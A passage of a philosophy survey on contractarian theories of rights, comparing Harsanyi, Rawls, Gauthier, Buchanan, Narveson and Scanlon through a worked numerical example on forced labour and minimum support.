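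On this account, C has a right against forced labour if a system of rules containing that right would produce more utility than one without it. With the numbers in the table, it would not. Harsanyi does not discuss such a case in his 1977 essay, though he praises the early utilitarians for challenging practices that people raised in slave-holding societies thought obviously justified. His arguments there also give reasons to think the table is unrealistic. If A and B can take whatever C produces, members of C have little reason to learn a skill or work well, which reduces what there is to take. People also value free choice for its own sake, which Harsanyi used to explain why morality should not regulate every minute of our lives. A forced labourer loses far more free choice than someone with a demanding conscience. Harsanyi (1985) also valued economic equality because an extra unit of wealth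 does less for someone who already has a lot (diminishing marginal utility). What A and B gain from C's labour may therefore be worth much less to them than it would be to C.

A small correction to the table could change the result. The total for one member of each group is 22 units under forced labour and 21 under the market with a minimum. If forced labour were more than one unit worse for C than the table shows, the market with a minimum would have the higher average.

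Harsanyi also excluded "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy and malice, from social utility. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. This partly answers Rawls's worry that a thin veil lets prejudice affect the choice, because any pleasure A takes in humiliating C would not count. But A's enjoyment of the goods C produces is not antisocial, so most of the 12 units would still count.

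The right against forced labour is therefore probably secure on Harsanyi's theory, but this depends on facts about incentives and satisfaction. Harsanyi accepted this kind of dependence elsewhere. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), his review of *A Theory of Justice*, he suggested that a poor country may need to curtail some civil liberties to start economic growth. He asked why a philosopher should tell such a country that no amount of development could justify even a small restriction. Rawls can reply that his priority of liberty applies only under reasonably favourable conditions, but the two would still disagree about a rich country that could become richer by restricting a liberty.

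### Whether the parties may use probabilities

Rawls agreed that if a person in complete ignorance uses probabilities, she should treat every possibility as equally likely, but he denied that she should use them. In his view, a probability needs some basis in evidence, and the parties have no evidence about who they are. He added that a party who gambled on a mere assumption of equal chances would find it hard to justify her choice to her descendants.

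Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you one of two bets for free. One pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the other pays $100 if he loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you take the first, you are treating his chance of winning as at least one half, and if you take the second, as at most one half. Decision theorists have proved more generally that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. By the same reasoning, a party who follows maximin acts as if she were practically certain to be the worst-off person in society. Harsanyi saw no justification for that, and he thought such a party's descendants would have the better complaint, because any of them who were not worst off could ask why she had given their interests so little weight.

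The election bet proves less than Harsanyi needed. Many people would rather bet $100 on a fair coin than on either side of an election they know nothing about. No single probability explains this, because they act as if the candidate's chances of winning and of losing were both below one half. Harsanyi would call them irrational because they violate his axioms, but then his argument depends on the axioms rather than the bet, and someone who finds the preference reasonable can reject one of them.

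Another difficulty is that Rawls's parties do not know how many people occupy each position in their society. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that neither of Harsanyi's arguments works without this information. In the example the three groups are equally large. If C made up half the population and A and B a quarter each, the average would be 5.5 under forced labour and 6.25 under the market with a minimum, so Harsanyi's party would choose the latter. She therefore needs to know how many people are in each group, besides having an equal chance of being any person.

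### Whether maximin is irrational

Harsanyi argued against maximin with a choice between two jobs. One is dull and badly paid, but it is in New York, where you live. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago, and you would have to take a flight that might crash. Since death is worse than a dull job, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the plane is and however much you want the Chicago job. A person who always followed the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi granted that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to the same choice or nearly the same one.

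Harsanyi also argued that the difference principle, which resembles maximin, has unacceptable results. Suppose a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. Harsanyi took the difference principle to require treating the cancer patient because he is worse off. Rawls replied in 1974 that his principle was "a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for such decisions. In a postscript, Harsanyi said that scale was irrelevant, since a country must also decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most seriously ill. This is a good answer to a defence based on the number of people affected, but it is weaker against Rawls's full theory, which measures advantage by primary goods and does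 not count a person as worst off simply because he is ill.

The Chicago job choice also fails at least one of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, because the person choosing cares a great deal about getting more than the guaranteed minimum. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role, so the more important question is whether a party who knew the probabilities could still reasonably refuse to gamble with her basic liberties.

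Daskal traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one and the middling one to a terrible one. Given Harsanyi's other axioms, continuity implies that she should give up the middling outcome for a gamble between the good and terrible ones if the chance of the terrible one is small enough. Harsanyi's party could therefore give up a right against forced labour for a small gain. If forcing one person in a million to work gave everyone else an extra hundredth of a unit of utility, the gains would add up to about 10,000 units, and the party would accept the arrangement unless the labourer lost more than that.

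A follower of Rawls can reject continuity and hold that no gain in income is worth risking a basic liberty, however small the risk. Daskal thinks this is the most natural reply but doubts that it succeeds. People take painkillers for headaches despite a tiny risk that the pills will wreck their most important plans, and this does not seem foolish. He argues that rejecting continuity may support part of Rawls's first principle but cannot save the difference principle, because a somewhat lower income is not the kind of disaster this reply requires.

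### Decision theory or moral ideals

Harsanyi said that his model and Rawls's rest on almost identical assumptions, and that Rawls made a "technical mistake" by using a bad decision rule. The philosopher Derek Parfit criticised Rawls's veil instead. The veil is meant to make the parties impartial, but a party with an equal chance of being anyone is already impartial, since she has no way to favour herself. Hiding the probabilities as well doesn't make her more impartial, so Parfit saw no good reason for Rawls's thicker veil except that it helps him avoid utilitarianism.

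Rawls did have other reasons. He objected to using probabilities without evidence, and he worried about desires formed under unjust institutions. The second reason does not quite answer Parfit's charge, because a veil could hide people's desires and still let each party assume an equal chance of being anyone. Rawls also openly adjusted the conditions of the choice until they led to principles that matched his considered judgements. This was part of his method of "reflective equilibrium", in which a theorist revises general principles and particular judgements until they agree. Daskal objects that a Rawlsian who defends the thick veil in this way may still have a case against utilitarianism, but that the case then rests on the judgements that shaped the veil and no longer comes from the original position in any meaningful sense.

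Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks that both sides have moral reasons for their models and that neither has simply made a mistake in decision theory. On his reading, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, in which different people's interests merge into a single social interest. Rawls leaves the probabilities out to protect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not compensate another for her loss. A single person can sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of two good ones. Harsanyi's party reasons the same way about being in C, treating it as a bad outcome outweighed by the chances of being in A or B, but the actual members of C never get to be in A or B.

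Some of Harsanyi's writing supports Moehler's reading. Harsanyi gave a second justification for equal probabilities, that they express the "purely moral principle" that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. In 1977 he also conceded that we cannot show by reason alone that anyone must be moral, only what follows if a person wants to serve everyone's interests in a rational way. Both remarks make it hard to regard the equal-chance assumption as a result of decision theory alone. The technical questions still matter on Moehler's reading, because if maximin were irrational under every description of the parties, Rawls could not use it to express any ideal.

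### Other attitudes to risk

Harsanyi's party is risk-neutral about utility, while a party who follows maximin considers only the worst case. Recent philosophers have examined the attitudes between these. Lara Buchak, in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017), keeps the probabilities but lets a party give extra weight to worse outcomes. She argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we do not know, we should err on the side of caution. In the resulting view, everyone's interests count, but those of the relatively worse off count more.

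In the example, the choice changes as a party becomes more cautious. The weights below are invented. They apply, in order, to the worst, middle and best positions under each schedule.

| Weights on worst, middle and best positions | Schedule chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 (Harsanyi) | Forced labour |
| 4 : 3 : 2 | Market with a minimum |
| 8 : 2 : 1 | Highest minimum |
| Worst position only (maximin) | Highest minimum |

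Mildly cautious parties would reject forced labour, but they would have to be considerably more cautious to prefer the highest minimum. So a theorist who wants a decent minimum and a right against forced labour does not need anything as extreme as maximin, at least with these numbers. But the right then depends on how cautious the parties are, and the theorist has to justify describing them that way.

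In *Ambiguity aversion behind the veil of ignorance* (2021), H. Orri Stefánsson considers parties who dislike unknown probabilities, like the people who prefer to bet on the coin, and argues that this attitude supports a form of egalitarianism. Johan Gustafsson and Hun Chung think Rawls's argument fails for other reasons. Gustafsson (2018) argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they could not assign probabilities to being anyone in particular. In *Rawls's self-defeat* (2020), Chung claims that Rawls's own assumptions would lead the parties to choose utilitarianism. Experiments on how cautious real people are in such choices cannot settle how cautious the parties ought to be.

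### Which rules the original position can support

De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024), in *Original position arguments*, ask which rules for social choice such arguments could support. In their model, each person's benefit depends on the option chosen and on the state of the world, which nobody knows. Someone in the original position also doesn't know who she is, so she considers every combination of a state of the world and an identity she might have.

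They assume that a rational chooser considers only her own possible benefits, and that her choice doesn't change if the states of the world or the options are renamed, or if every state is copied the same number of times. They then prove that an original-position argument can support a social rule if and only if the rule is unaffected by two kinds of swap, provided that each swap is the same for every option. One kind exchanges the benefits of different people within a state, and the other exchanges one person's benefits between states.

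Their small example shows what this excludes. It has two people, here called Ann and Ben, and two states. Each of the last four columns scores the options by a different social rule, treating the states as equally likely.

| Option | State 1 (Ann, Ben) | State 2 (Ann, Ben) | Average benefit | Worst possible benefit | Lower of their two expected benefits | Expected benefit of whoever is worse off in each state |
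|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under option a, Ann always gets 0 and Ben always gets 1. Option b gives each of them a chance of getting 1, and option c always treats them equally. Many people would think a the least fair. But someone who does not know whether she is Ann or Ben, or which state she is in, faces four possibilities under every option, two that give her 0 and two that give her 1, so she has no basis for preferring any option. Harsanyi's rule (first column of scores) and the simple version of the difference principle (second column) both rank the options equally. The rules in the last two columns give some of the options different scores, but the theorem shows that no original-position argument of this form supports either of these rules.

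The theorem does not decide between Rawls and Harsanyi, since maximin yields the simple difference principle and expected utility yields the average. It does show that neither rule accounts for Ann's complaint that option a puts the whole burden on her, when the risk would have been shared under option b. Rawls could still condemn a society like option a for denying Ann fair equality of opportunity, but that principle concerns access to positions, which the model's single numbers do not represent.

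De Coninck and Van De Putte say a theorist could reject either original-position arguments or the last two rules, depending on which she finds less convincing. They also suggest a richer model that separates a party's ignorance about who she is from her ignorance about the world. She could then notice that under option a one person loses in every state, and an original-position argument could support either of those two rules. Simply letting her choice depend on the names of the states would not help, because every social rule would then have some original-position argument in its favour.

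## Gauthier, Buchanan and Narveson: parties who know their position and bargain

Rawls and Harsanyi both ask a member of A to accept terms she would have chosen without knowing she belonged to A. Since she does know, she can ask why a choice made in ignorance should matter to her now. Contractarians in the narrow sense avoid this question by letting the parties know their talents, property and strength. Each party agrees only to terms that leave her better off than she would be without them, so a real person in the same position has a reason of her own to comply.

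Gauthier asked what use a theory of morals could be unless it showed that each person's own reason endorses the duties it recommends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians hope to replace "why be moral?" with the less troubling question "why be rational?" Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan addressed self-interested people for a more practical reason, which was that they thought bad behaviour drives out good, because people who see a few self-seekers around them start to act the same way. Buchanan also wanted to avoid assuming that people are equal, since a critic could refute a theory built on that assumption by pointing out how unequal they are.

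Parties who know their positions will rank the schedules of rights differently, so they need a rule for choosing which deal to make.

### Two rules for dividing the gains

Party i gets dᵢ without an agreement and Uᵢ under a given schedule, so she gains Uᵢ − dᵢ by agreeing to it. A party refuses any schedule that would make her worse off than no agreement, and because the agreement has to be unanimous, her refusal eliminates that schedule. In the example, a member of C gets 1 without an agreement and 0 under forced labour, so she vetoes forced labour, which Harsanyi's party would have chosen. The parties then bargain over the other three schedules.

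In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the option with the largest product of gains:

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

Because the rule multiplies the gains, proportional changes matter. Adding a minimum to the market cuts A's gain from 7 to 6, about 14 per cent, but raises B's gain by a quarter and C's by half, so the product rises. Moving on to the highest minimum halves A's gain and cuts B's by a fifth to raise C's by a third, so the product falls.

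Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, starts from the most that each party could claim. Let Mᵢ be the most that party i could get under any schedule that the others would still accept. Her relative concession is the share of her greatest possible gain that she gives up:

(Mᵢ − Uᵢ) / (Mᵢ − dᵢ)

A party's concession is 0 if she gets everything she could have claimed and 1 if she is no better off than with no agreement. As *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992) explains, the parties find the largest concession that each division would require of anyone and choose the division where this is smallest. In the example, A could claim at most 11, B at most 7 and C at most 5. The table leaves out lotteries between schedules to keep the arithmetic simple.

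| Schedule | Gains of A, B, C | Nash product | Relative concessions of A, B, C | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market without a minimum | 7, 4, 2 | 56 | 0, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Market with a minimum | 6, 5, 3 | 90 | 0.14, 0, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest minimum | 3, 4, 4 | 48 | 0.57, 0.20, 0 | 0.57 |

Both rules select the market with a minimum. C gets a right to support even though neither A nor B cares how she does.

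Unlike Harsanyi's average, neither rule requires us to compare one person's utility with another's. If we triple all of C's numbers, including what she gets with no agreement, every Nash product triples and every relative concession stays the same, so the choice doesn't change.

The two rules can still give different results. Suppose someone adds a schedule that would give A 20 and leave B and C barely better off than with no agreement. Its Nash product is tiny, so parties using Nash's rule still choose the market with a minimum. Under Gauthier's rule, A can now claim 20, so every other schedule requires a larger concession from her. The largest concession becomes 0.56 without a minimum and 0.63 with one, so the parties choose the market without a minimum, and C loses her right to support because of a schedule that nobody would choose. Nash's independence axiom excludes such effects. Gauthier's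 rule belongs to a group that relies instead on a monotonicity axiom, which roughly requires that a party not lose out when the possibilities improve in her favour. Gauthier switched to Nash's solution in 1993 and later adopted a less formal approach closer to his original one. Some theorists, including Robert Sugden and John Thrasher, doubt that rationality requires any one solution.

### How the no-agreement point changes the result

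Suppose A seizes power before the talks begin and can keep it if they fail. The no-agreement benefits are now 9 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Each of the four schedules would still give everyone what it gave before.

A now refuses the highest minimum, which would give her only 7. Forced labour leaves C no better off than she is now, so its Nash product is 0. The market without a minimum has a Nash product of 30 and a largest relative concession of 0.25, while the market with one has a product of 24 and a largest concession of 0.50. (If we count forced labour as acceptable to C because it leaves her no worse off, the largest concessions become 0.44 and 0.67.) Both rules therefore select the market without a minimum.

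The society can afford a minimum as easily as before, but C no longer has a right to one, because A needs an agreement less than she did and can hold out for better terms. A theorist who uses either formula must therefore decide whether A's seizure of power should count, and Buchanan and Gauthier gave opposite answers.

### Buchanan's natural distribution and the slave contract

Buchanan thought people should bargain from wherever they would end up without law. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), whose fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, is on Econlib, describes two people who share an island and have no rights. At first each lives on what he gathers, one putting in six units of effort for ten bananas and the other five units for twelve. But each could do better by raiding the other's store, so both have to guard what they have. They keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing how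 much effort he puts into gathering, guarding and stealing. Buchanan called the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from Winston Bush. Nobody has rights yet, but each person can predict roughly what he will end up with, so he can tell whether a deal would improve on it.

The first deal is a kind of disarmament. Both people waste effort on attack and defence, so both gain if they agree to cut back together. They may then agree to respect each other's property, but sometimes only if one gives the other some goods. For example, a productive islander may have a neighbour who can gather very little but steals well. The neighbour lives better as a thief than he would on his own produce, so he will not agree to respect property unless he gets something in return. The productive islander may still be better off giving him some goods in exchange for peace.

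The same thing can happen in the example if C steals from A so successfully that the no-agreement benefits are 3 for A, 2 for B and 3.5 for C. C then refuses a market without a minimum, and both bargaining rules select the highest minimum. Rawls's parties would choose the same schedule by maximin, but here it is chosen because theft has improved C's no-agreement position.

Even when a deal benefits everyone, each person would do better by breaking it while the others kept it. Buchanan thought two people could manage this problem, because each knows the other will retaliate. In a large group, one person's conduct barely affects how the rest behave, so many people would cheat and the agreement would collapse. He therefore has the parties also agree on an enforcer, like two boys who appoint a referee before a game of marbles. This enforcer is the state, which protects the rights people have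 agreed on but does not define them. Gauthier relied more on people's dispositions. He argued that a person who reliably keeps agreements with others who keep theirs does better than one who cheats whenever cheating is advantageous, because more people will cooperate with someone reliable.

Buchanan also considered people so unequal that some could kill the others. The strong may prefer to let the weak work and then take what they produce. In a "slave contract", the weak agree to produce goods for the strong in exchange for keeping somewhat more than bare subsistence, and both sides avoid the effort of fighting. Buchanan admitted that this was a tortuous interpretation of slavery, but he wanted his theory to cover every institution.

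A severe enough threat produces such a contract in the example. C vetoed forced labour because she was better off with no agreement. Suppose A can now threaten her with something worse, so that the no-agreement benefits are 9, 1 and −2. The Nash product is 54 for forced labour, 50 for the market without a minimum and 36 for the market with one, so Nash's rule selects forced labour. Gauthier's rule selects the market without a minimum, because forced labour would require C to give up two-thirds of her greatest possible gain. Gauthier's rule protects her better here, but A still benefits from the threat, since C again gets no minimum.

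Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, stresses that Buchanan was explaining how slavery could arise and did not think it was just. Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan answered in 1988 that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that a slave has no feasible alternative while the master is there. This seems mistaken, because the master removed the alternatives, and by the same reasoning a captor could avoid the charge of coercion by making escape impossible.

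The slave contract also creates a problem for reform. Buchanan wanted existing rights to change only with the consent of everyone who holds them. Meadowcroft and others infer that slave owners could veto abolition unless someone paid them to accept it, as the British government did in 1833. Meadowcroft proposes adding a right to leave any arrangement, which he thinks fits Buchanan's view of individuals. Buchanan refused to assume any rights before agreement, because he thought this would impose outside values on the parties. However, the right to leave can protect someone too weak to bargain for it only if it does not depend on the bargain.

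### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected Buchanan's no-agreement point. He also rejected Harsanyi's, which is what the parties would get if they carried out the threats that most improve their bargaining positions. Gauthier thought people should bargain from a situation in which nobody has taken advantage of anyone else. He adapted this condition from Robert Nozick, who holds that rights precede any contract. Nozick was interpreting Locke's requirement that a person who takes something unowned leave "enough, and as good" for others.

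Gauthier's proviso forbids bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. I worsen your situation if you would have been better off without me, and I better mine through interacting with you if I do better than I would have done without you. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, discuss Gauthier's example of a man who dumps waste in a river and kills fish that a woman downstream relies on. He makes her worse off but does not violate the proviso, because he would have dumped the waste anyway and so gains nothing from her presence. According to *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, he would violate it if the two later traded and the damage to her fishing had improved his terms.

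Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, emphasises that the proviso forbids worsening another person's situation but does not require anyone to improve it. The rights it supports are therefore negative ones. Gauthier derived an exclusive right to one's own body and abilities as follows:

1. If I were alone, I could use my own abilities but nobody else's. When I go on using them in your presence, I neither gain from your being there nor make you worse off.
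2. If I had to stop using them, I would be worse off.
3. If you use my abilities without my consent, you gain from my presence. You also interfere with my own use of them, which makes me worse off.
4. The proviso therefore lets me use my abilities and forbids you to use them without my consent.

Property rights need further argument. Someone who takes crops I grew benefits from my labour at my expense, so I have a claim against her. To justify exclusive ownership of land, Gauthier also claimed that private ownership is productive enough to benefit everyone. *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* argues that this has an odd consequence. If all the landowners but one voluntarily returned their land to common use, the last owner would lose most of the benefits of living among private owners, so the others might violate the proviso by giving up their own property.

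All these rights hold before the bargaining starts. In the example, A's seizure of power violates the proviso, so Gauthier would not let the parties bargain from 9, 1 and 0. He might have to adjust the original figures too, because some of what A gets without an agreement may be goods A has taken from B and C. Members of C also already have a right against forced labour, so A cannot get better terms by threatening to enslave them.

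### Whether the proviso yields these rights

Hubin and Lambeth agree that people should bargain from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they deny that the proviso correctly identifies those rights. They object, among other things, that Gauthier lets people worsen the situation of others when this is necessary to avoid worsening their own. He doesn't require the two harms to be proportionate, so a person could inflict an enormous harm to avoid a trivial one.

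They also describe two slave owners, one cruel and the other even crueller. If the cruel owner had never existed, the crueller one would have owned his slaves. The slaves are therefore better off than they would be in his absence, so by Gauthier's definition he has not worsened their situation. In the running example, A could defend forcing C to work on the grounds that B would otherwise have done so. Hubin and Lambeth set this problem aside, because Nozick faces a similar one and a better definition of worsening might solve it. Gauthier could instead compare the slaves' situation with how they would fare if nobody enslaved them, but that baseline already assumes that enslaving people is ruled out, which he was trying to derive from the proviso.

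The third step of the derivation assumes that using someone's body interferes with her own use of it. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a doctor who puts people into a trance at night, exploits their bodies for profit and leaves them fully rested. The victims never find out and lose no waking time. Gauthier could reply that utility depends on people's preferences as well as their experiences, and that the victims presumably prefer not to be used this way. This reply would restore the right, but it would make every preference relevant, including those that other people have manipulated. A father might raise his children to want only to serve him. Their preferences would be better satisfied with him present than absent, so the proviso would permit this.

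Preferences about other people cause the opposite problem. In another of their cases, Old McDonald farms one end of a valley very successfully, and Young McDougal moves into the other end and farms it badly. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, then the only farmer, and last the worse of two. McDougal's arrival therefore makes McDonald better off, but McDougal would be better off alone in the valley. McDonald violates the proviso by farming as well as he can, so he would have to compensate McDougal for the right to use his own abilities. This gives McDougal bargaining power that he doesn't seem to deserve.

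Gauthier excluded such cases by assuming that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. Hubin and Lambeth answer that real people compare themselves with others. Even someone who wants only material goods has reason to care whether her competitors are stronger or richer. If the agreement leaves out what people care about, it is unclear why they should find it rational to accept the result. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who let the parties know who they are so that real people could share their reasons. His argument works best in ordinary cases, where a person forced to work would have been better off alone. It is much less secure when someone else would otherwise have enslaved her, even though she needs the right just as much.

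### Locke's informed parties

People who enter a bargain with secure rights can still trade them away. In Rawls's reading of Locke, women and poorer men could rationally give up their equal political rights without anyone threatening them, if the propertied men simply refused to join on equal terms.

Gauthier's proviso does not obviously prevent this. A propertied man who refuses to share power with a labourer fails to improve the labourer's situation, but the labourer is no worse off than he would be if the propertied man were absent. The proviso therefore protects people from force more reliably than it protects their right to vote.

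The bargaining rules might still lead to an equal vote. If sharing power reduced the propertied men's gains by only a small fraction and greatly increased everyone else's, the Nash product would be higher with equal votes than without them. It could be higher without equal votes if sharing power would let the poor majority tax away most of what the rich gain from government.

### How Narveson reaches libertarian rights

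Narveson begins, like Hobbes, with people who face no restrictions and whose actions make life much worse for everyone. Nowakowski (2016), in *Contractarian Libertarianism of Jan Narveson*, explains how Narveson derives libertarianism from this starting point. People have different values, and an appeal to moral intuition cannot persuade someone whose intuitions differ. But whatever a person values, she will usually achieve more if others do not rob or attack her. So each person has reason to give up violence if others give it up too. The resulting rule, which Narveson called the Liberty Principle, lets people pursue their own ends as long as they do not use force against others. He thought everyone should accept it because it requires each person to give up very little and lets her benefit from voluntary exchange.

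Hume pointed out that a promise cannot explain why people ought to keep their promises. Sanders (2007), in *Contracting Justice*, quotes Narveson's reply that the social contract consists of mutual restraint, in which each person holds back on condition that others do. This contract doesn't require anyone to sign or say anything. Sanders compares it to tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player starts by cooperating and stops when the other player does. If someone refuses to restrain himself, Narveson thinks the others do him no injustice by using force in return.

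For exchange to work, people must also know who owns what, so Narveson has them first agree on private property. He does not include a right to support. He expects people to be willing to help others when the burden is small, but says they should not be "conscripted" into it. Since he thinks of rights as demands that others may enforce, one person's willingness to help another does not give the other a right to that help.

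In the example, Narveson would therefore favour the market without a minimum. Neither bargaining rule selected that schedule from the original no-agreement point, but it is the result if the parties bargain in two stages. Suppose they first agree to give up force and respect property, which gives them 11, 6 and 3. These become the no-agreement benefits when they then bargain over a minimum. The minimum would reduce A's benefit from 11 to 10, so she would veto it. Narveson's conclusion therefore depends on settling the negative rights first, and C has reason to object to this order. She could refuse to respect A's property until the agreement includes a minimum, as the thief on Buchanan's island did.

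Narveson can reply that C also gains from peace, and that she would be foolish to risk 3 for a chance at 4 when she gets only 1 with no agreement. But A would lose even more if the talks failed, since she would fall from 10 to 4. Both could lose by holding out, and the fact that nonviolence is a small sacrifice does not settle which of them should give way.

Leo Groarke objects that Narveson asks people to set aside their moral convictions when they bargain, though these are often a large part of who they are. Narveson answers that an agreement can accommodate people's interests but not their conflicting moral views, and that people remain free to live by those views in private. This answer is reasonable for someone whose convictions concern only her own life, but less so for someone who believes that a society must feed its poor, because that conviction is about the rules everyone lives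 under. Sanders accuses Narveson of ignoring particular people in particular circumstances, which is close to Narveson's own complaint about Rawls.

### Threat advantage and the reason to comply

Rawls refused to base justice on bargaining because, as he wrote in 1958, "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". In the example, C lost her right to a minimum when A seized power, but A's power to hurt her is no reason to think that she deserves less, and her own successful theft is no reason to give her more.

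Buchanan would reply that people have to bargain "from here, from where we are", as he puts it in Econlib's edition of *The Limits of Liberty*, and not from an imagined world in which they have a different history. If A can get 9 without an agreement, she has a reason to break one that gives her 7. In the next chapter, Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan suggests that people compare their present rights with the range of rights they could expect if everyone renegotiated. They are more likely to comply when their present rights fall within that range, even though they never took part in an original agreement.

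This explains why some sets of rights last longer than others, but it makes rights depend on power. If A grows stronger, C's rights may shrink to match what she could get in a new bargain. Buchanan can accept this as a description of what people will put up with, but it doesn't settle whether C has a moral right that A is violating.

Gauthier largely accepts Rawls's objection to threats, and the proviso is meant to remove them. But he still lets people profit from advantages they gained without harming anyone. Hardin points out in *Bargaining for Justice* that Gauthier's theory covers only how to divide what cooperation produces beyond what people could have produced on their own. A talented person brings more to the bargain and keeps whatever she could have made alone. Rawls would object to this too, because he thinks that nobody deserves her natural talents and that they therefore should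 not determine the basic terms of society.

The proviso also weakens A's reason to comply. If she has already seized power, Gauthier asks her to bargain as though she had not, and she can ask what she gets in return. He can answer that C will keep a fair agreement willingly but will abandon a forced one as soon as she can, as slaves would leave if their guards went home. In the example, the seizure raises A's final benefit only from 10 to 11, and guards could easily cost her more than that gain. This answer is much less convincing when force takes little effort and a large fortune depends on it. Gauthier held that the proviso has no rationale unless people expect to benefit from dealing with one another, so A has no reason to observe it towards people with nothing to offer in a bargain.

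## Scanlon: principles that no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's parties know their own positions, as Gauthier's do, but they do not bargain. Each wants to find principles that nobody else with the same aim could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". A right then seems to belong to the person whose objection rules out the alternatives.

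"Informed" excludes agreements that depend on superstition or false beliefs about the consequences of actions. "Unforced" excludes coercion and the pressure to accept bad terms because others can hold out longer. In the example, seizing power got A better terms under both bargaining rules, but it gains her nothing among Scanlon's parties.

Scanlon asks which principles people could reasonably reject, rather than which they could reasonably accept, because some people are unusually self-sacrificing. They might reasonably accept a principle that imposes severe hardship on them for the good of others, even though another principle would spare everyone anything so bad. Since they could also reasonably reject it, their willingness to accept it does not make the principle justifiable.

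A real member of A can still ask why she should care. Scanlon answers that most people want to be able to justify their conduct to others on grounds those others could not reasonably reject, and will make heavy sacrifices to avoid admitting that they can't. He does not claim that everyone has this desire. Nor does he try to show that morality serves the interests of someone without it, which is what Gauthier most wanted to prove. But on Scanlon's theory, C's rights do not depend on whether she has anything to offer A.

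### Why Scanlon drops the veil

Harsanyi and Rawls both replace the question of what everyone could accept with the question of what one self-interested person would choose without knowing their own position. Scanlon thinks that if everyone has reason to accept a principle, then I have reason to accept it even without knowing my position. But he denies that everyone must have reason to accept whatever I would choose in ignorance. I might accept a small chance of a terrible life in return for a high average, but the people who actually get that life can still object.

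Scanlon calls these people the Losers. Their objection is strong when their lives are very bad in absolute terms and would be much better under an alternative that burdens nobody else nearly as much. It weakens as their lives improve or the burden on others grows. Being worst off therefore does not by itself make their objection decisive, although it would under maximin.

Scanlon still finds the veil useful as a check on bias, since people tend to take their own advantages too seriously. He reads Rawls's remark about an enemy assigning people their places the same way, as a test of whether a principle is acceptable from every position. Rawls had considered letting informed parties look for unanimous agreement, but he thought they would settle only "a few rather obvious cases". Scanlon replies that he may expect less of moral argument than Rawls does. He adds that Rawls has to compare people's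 losses informally anyway to decide where the difference principle applies.

### How the test works

Someone who wants to test a principle can proceed as follows:

1. Ask what life would be like for people in each position if everyone could act on the principle.
2. Find the strongest objection that a person in each position would have to it.
3. Do the same for each alternative.
4. Compare the objections one person at a time. The principle fails if someone's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to an alternative.

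The objections in the second step rest on what Scanlon calls generic reasons. We cannot consult the aims of every individual, so we consider what people in a given position commonly have reason to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses a city that has to remove hazardous waste, which will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone who comes close. Officials could warn the public or work in secret. Warnings would make some people so curious that they climb the barriers, so more people would be hurt than if the work were secret. A woman who cannot resist a warning would be safer without one. But people in general have reason to want some control over the risks they face, and to object when officials hide information because they think the public can't handle it. She therefore cannot reasonably reject the policy of warning people, and everyone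 has a claim to be warned.

*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) points out that generic reasons operate in only some of the cases that a principle covers, so the principle seems to reach too far. Scanlon's earlier essay *Rights, Goals and Fairness* (1978) suggests a reply. He notes that on a particular day I may not care whether a policeman searches me, but I still have reason to want the right to refuse. This explains why people should have a general right to privacy, but it is less clear that it explains why a search wrongs me on a day when I don't care.

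People can object to a principle on grounds other than how well their lives go. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it, and a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on it. Everyone else could reject that rule because it treats race as a ground for privilege, even if the alternative is that nobody may walk on the grass. But objections must be personal. As Parfit notes, Scanlon does not let anyone reject a principle by appealing to impersonal values, such as the overall goodness of the outcome.

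Since each person objects only on her own behalf, a group cannot combine many small objections into a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example of this restriction, someone will suffer electric shocks unless we interrupt a sports broadcast that millions of people are enjoying. No viewer's objection to missing the match is nearly as strong as the victim's objection to the shocks, so we must stop the broadcast however many people are watching.

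### A right not to be killed for one's organs

*Rights, Goals and Fairness* argues in detail for a right against being used for the benefit of others. Scanlon wrote it before he developed his contractualism, and he called its view of rights broadly consequentialist. But he was already asking what could belong to a "unanimously acceptable basis for the assignment of rights", so most of the argument carries over to contractualism.

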